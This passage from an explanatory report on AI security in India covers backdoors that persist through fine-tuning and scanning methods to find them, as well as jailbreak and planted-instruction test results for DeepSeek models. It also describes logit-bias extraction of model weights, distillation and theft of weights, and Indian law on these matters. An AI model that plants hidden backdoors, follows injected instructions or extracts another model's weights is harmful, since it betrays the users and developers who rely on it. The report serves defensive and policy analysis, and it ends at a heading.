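where g_c and g_b are the slopes of the loss on clean and triggered examples, and g_b · g_c is the sum of their products, weight by weight. If that sum is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is near zero, the backdoor stays as it was, and if it is positive, clean training makes it stronger. An attacker can therefore start with a very low L_b and adjust the weights so that the two sets of slopes conflict less. Zhan and colleagues did both without using the developer's data, though their attacker knew what kind of task the developer had in mind.

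A buyer who checked a model against its published score would sometimes have noticed the attack's effect. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems, while its backdoored versions solved less than 7%. The same check would not have worked for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its clean version had solved none of the problems.

Other experiments found that backdoors persist after fine-tuning. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned a compromised agent on up to 5,000 clean examples and found the backdoor highly persistent. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, which a search for suspicious words would miss. After fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task, the model still leaked its confidential instructions about 40% of the time when triggered. Its news-sorting accuracy was 91.55%, close to a clean model's 91.68%.

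### What inspection and scanning can find

Engineers can search ordinary software for a suspicious command, but they cannot find a model's backdoor this way because its effect can be spread over many weights that the model also uses for normal tasks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

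*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports more success on small models. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of the suspect model, then looks for words to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly, compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger. However, the models had only about 360 million weights, and an attacker who trained against the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor. The Pune firm also has no trusted model to subtract, because it suspects the base model itself.

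Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors by prompting a model to repeat fragments of its training data, since backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It then tests whether the model's attention concentrates on those fragments regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether they make its output unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code, which is what an attacker would want from a coding assistant.

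A third method compares a suspect model with an imitation of it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a public model to reproduce the suspect's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. Where the two models then differed, the suspect might be doing something that the ordinary prompts had not revealed. In one test, prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above normal, and prompts on related subjects scored 3.7 above. An auditor could therefore get a hint without guessing the trigger. But the researchers had deliberately included some subjects close to the triggers, and an auditor whose prompts stay far from the trigger may learn nothing.

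Some backdoors may be impossible to find with any practical test. Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network so that no efficient test finds it. Khilar also cites an argument suggesting that backdoors planted through poisoned data are easier to reconstruct, because the model had to learn them from examples. The Pune firm can't assume it faces the easier kind, because whoever publishes a model has full control over its weights.

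It could instead try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor whose trigger they knew, then trained it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. These results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and the original backdoors had not undergone the kind of preparation that Zhan and colleagues used. The TrojAI programme considered complete removal an unsolved problem.

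### India's dependence and its treatment of Chinese models

India depends on imports for AI chips as well as models. By late 2025 the government's shared pool had over 38,000 AI processors, all of foreign design. Palit and Kaur (2026), in *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, put India's research spending at 0.6% of GDP, compared with 2.4% in China, and note that foreign technology firms hold much of India's digital data on their servers. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on AI chip exports that would have covered India, but withdrew them in May before they took effect. If a supplier stopped selling chips to India, Indian firms would still have the models they had already downloaded.

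Indian officials at first treated the Chinese company DeepSeek's app differently from its models. On 29 January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. Both the American and the Chinese service send what users type to a company's servers. The next day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. MeitY later included DeepSeek-R1 in its pilot safety tests.

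In July 2020 India's finance ministry required bidders from countries that share a land border with India, including China, to register before they could win government contracts. The rule applies to bidders, so it does not appear to cover an Indian firm that downloads the weights of a Chinese model for free and sells the government a product built on them.

Tests have found weaknesses in DeepSeek models that local hosting would not remove. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. With a common jailbreak, the most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American models. The US government has an interest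 in the outcome, but anyone can download the same models and repeat such tests.

Two months later the American security company CrowdStrike reported a result that matters more for a coding assistant. DeepSeek-R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompts were neutral, and in 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial operator in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted this behaviour and suggested it could be a side effect of political training. Whatever the cause, the firm would need to test with the names, places and subjects its customers use.

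Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their method scored 0.54 at ranking the relevant prompts, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.16. This is evidence that the model treats those topics differently, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

### Whether local hosting and Indian models reduce the risk

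Palit and Kaur set out the case for reducing dependence on imported systems, which are often opaque. Foreign governments or companies could also control access, features and prices, which would do the most harm in a geopolitical standoff. Running an open-weight model in Mumbai removes part of this risk, because the bank's code stays in India and nobody abroad can switch the model off or replace it with a new version. Using a model trained by an Indian developer reduces the risk further, because a bank can question, audit and, if necessary, sue that developer.

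Critics can reply that most of the exposure has only moved. A backdoor in the weights works equally well on a server in Mumbai or Hangzhou, and the local server operator now has the access that the foreign one had. An Indian model may also derive partly from foreign ones. Sarvam-M started from a French model, and Palit and Kaur report that Sarvam AI relies on synthetic data because good Indian data is scarce. If a foreign model generated that data, some of its behaviour could carry over to the Indian model. Nearly every developer also uses the same public libraries and imported chips.

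The critics are right that local hosting does not remove risks in the weights, but their argument is weaker on confidentiality and continuity of service. For the Pune firm, local hosting is worth paying for if the bank's code is sensitive, but the firm would still need to test the model just as thoroughly. Training a model in India would also address the risks in the weights, but it would cost far more. Palit and Kaur favour combining public-private partnerships with open-source collaboration. An Indian agency could follow this approach by adapting foreign models for routine work and reserving models with known training data for tasks where a hidden failure would do serious harm.

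### CERT-In's AI bill of materials

An agency can make such choices only if it knows what its systems contain. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. On 9 July 2025 CERT-In issued *Technical Guidelines on SBOM*, which extended the SBOM to AI and set out 19 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The table fills them in for the Pune firm's imaginary product.

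| CERT-In's element | Entry for the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Model name | BankCode Assistant |
| Model version | 1.3, with the exact release of the base model and a hash of each weights file |
| Model type | Text generation, for program code |
| Model developer | The Pune firm; base model from a named foreign laboratory |
| Model licensing information | Apache 2.0 for the base model; commercial licence for the fine-tuned version |
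| Software dependencies | Operating system, PyTorch and 140 other packages, each with its version |
| ML models and algorithms | Transformer network with 7 billion weights, adapted by supervised fine-tuning |
| Model performance metrics | Repairs 31% of 400 test bugs |
| Data source | Base model: not disclosed. Fine-tuning: the bank's own code archive |
| Data sets | 5,000 bug fixes, collected in August 2026, with customer data removed |
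| Hardware | Two rented AI processors in a Mumbai data centre |
| Security requirements | Encrypted storage; access for 60 named programmers |
| Input | Code and bug reports |
| Output | Code and proposed commands |
| Intended usage | Repairs to internal software, each approved by a programmer |
| Out of scope usage | Changes to live payment systems |
| Environmental impact | 60 kilowatt-hours for fine-tuning |
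| Vulnerabilities | One medium-severity flaw in a library, with its public reference number |
| Attestations | The firm's digital signature on the weights and on this record |

Under the guidelines, AI products supplied to government, public-sector and essential-service bodies "must be accompanied by AIBOM". This wording appears under recommendations, and the law firm AZB & Partners considers the guidelines not legally binding but likely to influence procurement (*CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines*, 2025). Auditors may also ask for the AIBOM. AZB's list of minimum elements includes adversarial testing results, but CERT-In's table does not, so a buyer who wants them should require them in the contract.

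In May 2026 the G7 countries and the European Union published their own minimum elements for AI, which Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes as voluntary. India did not co-author them, so Indian exporters may have to satisfy two lists for AI. This is easier if they keep the record in SPDX or CycloneDX, the machine-readable formats that CERT-In recommends. For ordinary software, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), updated in July, lists CERT-In as a co-author.

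### What the record reveals after a compromise

Suppose a package index announces that one version of a library contained code for stealing passwords. A supplier with an up-to-date AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can search for that version and find out within minutes which of its products contain it. CERT-In asks suppliers to then send a notice that classes each product as not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A customer such as a bank then knows which access keys to replace, without waiting for engineers to reconstruct what they installed months ago.

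The record is also useful if a laboratory warns that an altered copy of its model is circulating, because the firm can compare the hash in its record with the official one. CERT-In's table has no separate field for this hash, so the example puts it under the version. A firm that wrote only "version 1.3" would have met the minimum but still not know which copy it had used.

Poisoned data is much harder to trace. The entry "not disclosed" is accurate, because developers of open-weight models rarely publish all their training data. Even a complete list might not reveal poisoning, since the entry for the bank's archive would still be accurate if a dishonest contractor had planted a bug fix there. The vulnerabilities field covers only known flaws, so it would omit a backdoor that nobody has found. If researchers cast doubt on the base model, its status could remain "under investigation" indefinitely,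 because no current scan can clear it.

A bill of materials also does not show what happened on the server after installation. If an intruder replaces the model's weights, the record still describes the file that the firm installed, so the firm has to check the running system against the record.

### Signing and verifying model files

A digital signature makes that check possible. The publisher calculates a hash of the file and signs it with a private key:

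h = SHA-256(file), s = Sign(private key, h).

The firm recalculates the hash h from its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature s matches. Changing a single weight makes the check fail. At two bytes per weight, the Pune firm's model takes up 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in under a minute. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs all of a model's files together, which also protects the chat template and any code that comes with the weights.

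The firm should verify the files when it downloads them and again each time the server loads them. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its weights, so the firm must then sign its own version. The laboratory's signature does not cover a copy compressed by someone else, so it is safer to download the original, verify it and compress it in-house.

CERT-In's definition of attestations allows a signature on "the model or AIBOM". A buyer should ask for both, because a signature on the AIBOM alone does not show that the file on the server is the one described. Even a valid signature on the model proves only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A laboratory that planted a backdoor could sign the model, and so could an impostor with a lookalike name and their own key. The buyer therefore needs to get the real publisher's key from a separate, trusted source and set its software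 to reject any model that fails the signature check.

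## Theft and copying of models, and what Indian law protects

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a model file, but a stolen copy has the same signature. Outsiders without access to the file may still calculate part of the model from its answers to queries (model extraction) or train their own model on those answers (distillation). Indian law protects much better against copying the file than against copying the model's behaviour.

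### Copying the weights file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why thieves would want a model's weights. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computing to run the model and the network's design, which they may be able to infer from the weights file. The owner cannot monitor or restrict what the stolen copy does.

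The thief may be an intruder, an employee or someone who works for the cloud provider. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company gave the weights to approved researchers. In 2024 the head of the French company Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required a break-in. An Indian developer who installs a secret model on a client's servers runs the same risk of a leak.

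The size of the file determines how quickly it can leave over a network. A model with 105 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up

105 billion × 2 bytes = 210 gigabytes = 1,680 gigabits.

A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second would move this in 28 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 19 days, which gives security staff time to notice a steady stream of data to an unfamiliar address. The slower connection can still serve customers, because text is small. If an English reply takes up 2,500 bytes, 1 megabit per second is enough for 50 replies a second. Hindi characters usually take three bytes each, so the same connection could carry about 17 Hindi replies of the same length each second.

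| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model, 1 million weights | 2 megabytes | 0.016 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Coding assistant, 7 billion weights | 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| Language model, 105 billion weights | 210 gigabytes | 28 minutes | 19 days |
| Language model, 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |

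A cap on outgoing traffic therefore protects the largest models best and does nothing for a bank's fraud detector. Thieves can also compress a model to get it out faster. At half a byte per weight, the 105-billion-weight model would take about five days, with some loss of quality. The cap also doesn't stop an employee from copying a model onto a portable disk.

For small models, the owner has to control who can read the weights file. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to its weights. A programmer can get the model's answers through an interface that accepts queries but has no command for copying the file.

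### RAND's security levels

RAND wrote its report with the security company Irregular. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
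| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

It is hard to tell which level the leading laboratories have reached, because they do not publish it. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could give only a personal estimate and said that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable model in May 2025, it said they did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, which puts the protections below SL4 by RAND's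 definitions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements for data centres.

RAND designed the levels for frontier laboratories, but an Indian bank could aim for SL3, since its usual adversaries are criminal gangs and dishonest staff.

Even if a developer secures its model file, someone can still steal the knowledge of how to make the model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge, some of it can leak in a brief conversation. At Sarvam AI, about 15 people build the language models, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*. A rival could learn a great deal by hiring one of them.

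### What a language model's scores reveal

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. To get the scores, it multiplies its last hidden layer, a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far, by a table of weights W with one row per token:

z = W · g(p),

where p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden layer and z the list of scores. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary independently.

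Suppose the hidden layer has two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are then a, b and a + b. The last score is always the sum of the other two, so every set of scores lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who compares the scores for several prompts can spot this rule and learn from it that the hidden layer has two numbers and how the rows of W relate to one another.

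With a real model, the outsider collects the scores for more than h prompts and finds h by counting the independent directions they span. The same calculation gives W, but only up to a change of units, because doubling every number in the hidden layer and halving every weight in W would leave the scores unchanged.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The service returned only the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the score of any token. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside a reference token R. For each lifted token i,

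z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B,

where y is the log-probability that the service returned. Each query thus revealed four scores relative to R, and further queries filled in the rest.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden layer | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
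| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. This was the first time anyone had extracted exact information of this kind from a commercial language model, but W is a small part of the model. In a model with 105 billion weights, a hidden layer of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, W would hold about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers underneath, whose calculations are not linear, and no immediate practical harm from the extraction of W.

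OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. One defence the researchers proposed is to stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but not impossible. With biases alone, the researchers could still recover a score in fewer than four queries on average. They also warned that attackers have often defeated systems for detecting hostile queries.

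Simple models give away much more. Many banks and lenders use a formula that turns n features of a payment or an applicant into a probability P:

log(P / (1 − P)) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + b.

A logistic regression model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, one weight for each feature and a constant. An outsider who can choose the features and see exact probabilities needs only n + 1 well-chosen queries to solve for them, or 31 queries for a model with 30 features. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this against commercial prediction services in 2016. An Indian company that sells credit scores to lenders can make this attack harder by rounding the score or returning only a broad band.

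### Training a rival model on the answers

Distillation recovers none of the original weights. The copier sends prompts x, collects the replies y, and adjusts the weights v of a different model to minimise the average of

−log P_v(y | x),

which makes that model more likely to give similar replies. Developers routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to train competing models this way.

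In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to specific researchers |
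| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and says the laboratories got it through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

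Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported these as the company's claims. Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three laboratories and no logs that an outsider could check. The company also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the laboratories it accuses and uses the allegations to argue for American limits on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed the accusation within a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic had faced a similar accusation itself, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

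None of this makes the figures wrong, and using false accounts is much harder to defend than training on another model's answers. But the number of exchanges does not establish Anthropic's further claim that the laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens, while a large model's training data runs to trillions. The exchanges could still have helped with reasoning, where good examples are scarce, but outsiders would need to see how the laboratory used them to know.

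Detection is difficult because no single account stands out. Anthropic's totals imply an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The company therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at a narrow skill. Honest customers can produce similar patterns. A safety test such as *IndicJR* sends each model tens of thousands of similar prompts, and an Indian outsourcing firm may send work for hundreds of clients through one set of accounts. Anthropic gives no error rates for its detectors. A copier who learns what triggers them can vary the prompts and spread them across more accounts.

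A provider can also make each reply less useful to someone trying to copy the model, for instance by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. This makes it harder for honest users to check the answer.

Indian developers could face such accusations themselves if they generate synthetic training data with a commercial model without checking that the provider allows it.

### Which Indian models are worth stealing

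CIOL reports that anyone can download Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights from AIKosh or Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, so nobody needs to steal them. The licence allows users to alter and sell the models as long as they keep the required notices. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value when the model is already public.

When a developer adapts a public model for a particular customer, the new weights may contain private data, such as things a lender's customers said in the call records used for fine-tuning. *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, a case study by NVIDIA, which supplies Sarvam's chips, names UIDAI, Tata Capital and Infosys as users of Sarvam's systems.

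Even if a bank's fraud-detection model cost little to train, a fraudster who steals it can test millions of invented payments on his own computer without the bank noticing, then use a stolen card only for the payments most likely to pass.

Military models are also valuable to thieves, because an adversary who has the weights of a drone's image-recognition model can calculate a pattern that hides a vehicle from it. Hemant Mohapatra, an investor in Sarvam, told Business Today that defence systems may have to run entirely cut off from the internet. That would prevent theft over the internet, but an enemy may still recover the model from a drone that crashes in its territory. To protect the model, designers can encrypt the weights and keep the key in a chip that erases it when someone opens the case.

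Indian data centres also run closed foreign models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's servers in Mumbai. If someone copied such a model there, a foreign company would bear most of the loss, but Indian police would be responsible for investigating. These weights are also the most likely in India to attract the state attackers described in SL4 and SL5.

### Whether publishing the weights weakens sovereignty

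The government supported Sarvam's models to help make India less dependent on foreign AI. CIOL notes that some observers doubt whether a model can be sovereign if anyone in the world may download and modify it. A foreign competitor can build a product on it without paying India. A hostile state can study its weights for weaknesses, and attacks that work on the public model may also work on versions that Indian banks or ministries have adapted. Sarvam can publish a safer version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

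Supporters of openness can answer that none of this takes the model away from India. An Indian agency that holds the weights can keep running the model if Sarvam fails or a foreign company buys it. Outside researchers can also test the model and report what they find, which few can do with a secret one.

The disagreement is partly about what sovereignty means. Publishing a model's weights helps if sovereignty means that nobody can cut India off, but not if it means having something that rivals lack. Independence seems more important for a general model that answers questions in Indian languages, because rivals already have stronger models. Secrecy matters more for a model that recognises military vehicles. The government can therefore fund open general models and keep specialised ones closed.

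India would need to control more than the weights. Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, told Business Today that sovereignty has to cover energy, chips, models and applications. Sarvam trained its models on 4,096 imported Nvidia processors, and keeping the weights secret would not have reduced its dependence on foreign chips.

### How a model gives away personal data

A thief may want a model for the data it learned from. A language model learns by predicting the text in its training data, which may include people's phone numbers. It learns general patterns from most text, but it may memorise a passage that is unusual or appears many times. A user who types the beginning of a memorised passage can get the rest.

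In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out passages that were unusually predictable for the model, and confirmed that more than 600 came from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, from which they collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. OpenAI blocked that prompt, but the memorised text was still in the model's weights.

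An attacker can also test whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the attacker concludes that record x was included if its loss, L(x), is below some threshold. If a model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis even though the model never outputs the record. These tests are often unreliable on large language models, which are trained on most of their data only once or a few times. They work better on small models trained repeatedly on the same records.

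Developers can remove duplicates and mask Aadhaar and account numbers before training. Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person's record, the training method M must satisfy

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

for every set S of possible trained models, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including someone's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The usual method limits how much each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. This lowers accuracy, and the loss is greatest for small groups, such as the few customers who write in Dogri.

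At the end of October 2026, MeitY published a handbook on its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a framework for how institutions share data for AI training. DEPA combines contractual permissions, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). A controlled environment can stop a developer from copying a hospital's records. But a trained model that leaves the environment can still contain memorised records, so the hospital also needs a limit on what the model may learn about any one patient.

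### Copyright, contract and confidence

Suppose a Mumbai company has trained a fraud-detection model and sells its predictions to banks. An engineer copies the weights before leaving for a rival, an intruder abroad downloads them, and a third party opens false accounts and uses the model's predictions to train a copy. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Anand and Anand, says India has no statute or case law specific to trade secrets in AI, so the company has to rely on general rules.

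Copyright covers computer programs as literary works, so it protects the company's source code. Whether it also protects the weights is doubtful. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that nobody authors weights in the traditional sense and that they may not qualify for copyright. The company can point to the Copyright Act, 1957, which includes tables and databases among literary works and treats whoever causes a computer-generated work to be created as its author. But Indian courts also expect some skill and judgment behind a work, and a judge may decide that the engineers exercised theirs on the training program and not on the weights it produced.

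Even if the weights qualify for copyright, it would help only against the engineer and the intruder, who copied the file. The distiller's model has different weights and copies only the original's behaviour. India's Supreme Court held in *R.G. Anand v. Delux Films* (1978) that copyright does not protect ideas. The Leaflet also cites a 2012 European judgment that a program's functions are not protected expression.

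Breach of confidence suits weights better. According to Chambers, a court asks whether the information is confidential, whether the other person received it under an obligation of confidence, and whether that person is trying to use or disclose it. A claim against an engineer who copied the file would probably meet all three conditions. In a 2023 case against a former employee of HCL Technologies, the Delhi High Court took the preliminary view that staff should not send company data to a personal email account without permission.

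The company has to show exactly what it wants to protect and what it did to keep it secret, and courts have turned away claimants who were vague about this. A hash identifies a weights file precisely, but the engineer's knowledge of which features catch fraud is much harder to specify. Mondaq's *Protecting Trade Secrets In India Without A Statute* explains that section 27 of the Indian Contract Act, 1872 generally makes it impossible to stop former employees from joining a competitor. The company can still forbid the engineer to use its secrets, but the line between a secret and general experience is often unclear.

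Speed matters because a court cannot make published information secret again. In *The hidden cost of Ctrl+V*, Sharma applies this point to public chatbots, arguing that the harm is complete as soon as an employee pastes in company secrets, as Samsung's engineers did in 2023. That seems too strong where the chatbot's provider has promised to keep the text confidential and not to train on it. The argument fits a weights file on a public download site much better.

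The company's best claim against the distiller is probably breach of its terms of service. A claim for breach of confidence is weaker, because the company sold the answers to anyone who paid. Chambers suggests that courts would look at whether the methods were honest, so the false accounts would count against the distiller. The company would also have trouble enforcing a judgment against someone abroad who signed up under an invented name.

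The company must also prove where a suspicious model came from. Before releasing its own model, it can add a harmless backdoor by training the model to give unexpected scores to a few secret, absurd payments, and record the list with a lawyer. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 in 100 chance of matching each score, its chance of matching ten would be 1 in 10²⁰. A distilled copy may not reproduce the scores unless the copier happened to query the original about similar payments.

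### Computer offences and data protection

The Information Technology Act, 2000 is well suited to the theft of a model file. Section 43 lets the victim claim compensation from anyone who downloads, copies or extracts data from a computer without the permission of its owner or the person in charge. Weights are plainly data, so a court need not decide whether they are a literary work. Section 66 makes the same acts a crime if done dishonestly or fraudulently, punishable by up to three years in prison. The Act also applies to offences committed from abroad against a computer in India, so it covers foreign intruders and would cover the theft of an American model from a server in Mumbai.

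The engineer had permission to use the file but not to take a copy to a rival, and section 43 covers unauthorised copying as well as unauthorised access. The section is harder to apply to the distiller, because the service was designed to answer queries and it's uncertain whether breaking the terms of service removes the permission to send them. False accounts again strengthen the company's case.

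Sharma also lists sections 43A, 72 and 72A among the Act's remedies for breaches of confidentiality. These would do little for the model's owner, because sections 43A and 72A concern personal information and section 72 applies to people who obtained material through powers under the Act.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 protects the people whose personal data an organisation holds. The organisation must take reasonable security safeguards for that data, with a penalty of up to ₹250 crore for failing to do so, and must report breaches to the Data Protection Board and the people affected. The government notified the rules on 14 November 2025, and under the timetable it set at the time, these duties take effect in May 2027.

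The Act does not mention model weights. It defines personal data as data about an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to it, which arguably includes weights from which someone can extract a customer's account number. If a regulator takes that view, a company whose model is stolen could also face a penalty for failing to protect it. Even a valuable model would fall outside the Act if it had memorised no personal data.

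### The proposed trade secrets statute

In October 2017, the government asked the Law Commission of India, its advisory body on legal reform, to consider laws on trade secrets and economic espionage. The commission's March 2024 report, *Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, recommends a dedicated statute and includes a draft, the Protection of Trade Secrets Bill, 2024. The commission advised against treating trade secrets as property and recommended exceptions for whistleblowers, the public interest, compulsory licensing and government use.

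Parliament has not passed the bill. Intepat's *The Protection of Trade Secrets Bill 2024* described it as a draft in June 2026, and in September Mondaq's article still counted India among the major economies without a trade secrets statute. According to Intepat, the bill offers only civil remedies, such as injunctions and damages, and would leave existing contract and criminal law in place.

The bill would mainly help the Mumbai company by giving it a clear right to sue the engineer or the intruder, without having to build a case from several older laws. It would probably change less for distillation. The commission observes that protection for a secret ends when someone else discovers it independently or by reverse engineering, and a distiller who opened an account honestly could claim to have done only that.

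The licensing clause could also affect foreign companies. A laboratory deciding whether to keep its weights in Mumbai or serve Indian customers from Singapore would want to know when the government could require it to share those weights. SpicyIP's *Law Commission’s 289th report* (2024) examines the advantages and drawbacks of the clause in its current form.

The draft does not cover theft on behalf of a foreign state, because the commission thought economic espionage needed a separate law. The Official Secrets Act, 1923 covers spying on defence secrets and could apply to the theft of a military model. It was not written to protect a bank's fraud detector or a company's language model, even if the thief works for a foreign agency.

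## What is known about real incidents in India

Police and courts can apply these laws only to attacks that someone has noticed. The AI-related attacks in India that CERT-In confirmed in October 2026 were intrusions by AI agents into ordinary computers. Press accounts of the agency's advisories that year do not mention any Indian model being poisoned, stolen or attacked with adversarial inputs.

### Confirmed, alleged and demonstrated cases

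Those official warnings therefore contain no confirmed attacks on Indian AI systems. Attacks could still have happened, and some could be documented in court files or a bank's own papers without appearing in a CERT-In advisory. All ten real incidents in MeitY's primer were foreign. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) separates crimes committed with AI from crimes against AI systems. Its list of crimes against AI systems includes poisoned data, flipped labels, copied models and backdoors that survive fine-tuning, but it gives no Indian example of any of them.

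The clearest allegation is the Ahmedabad case, in which police say a deepfake video passed an Aadhaar face check, but the video was a likeness of the victim, not a calculated perturbation. Anthropic's accusation of large-scale distillation did not involve an Indian model.

Researchers have jailbroken Indian models, though on a small scale. In MeitY's pilot, one of five three-turn jailbreaks worked on Sarvam-M. The main experiments on poisoning, backdoors and model extraction used foreign models or models the researchers trained themselves. Similarly built Indian systems probably share these weaknesses, but those experiments did not test an Indian bank's fraud detector or UIDAI's face matcher.

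### The advisory of 15 October 2026

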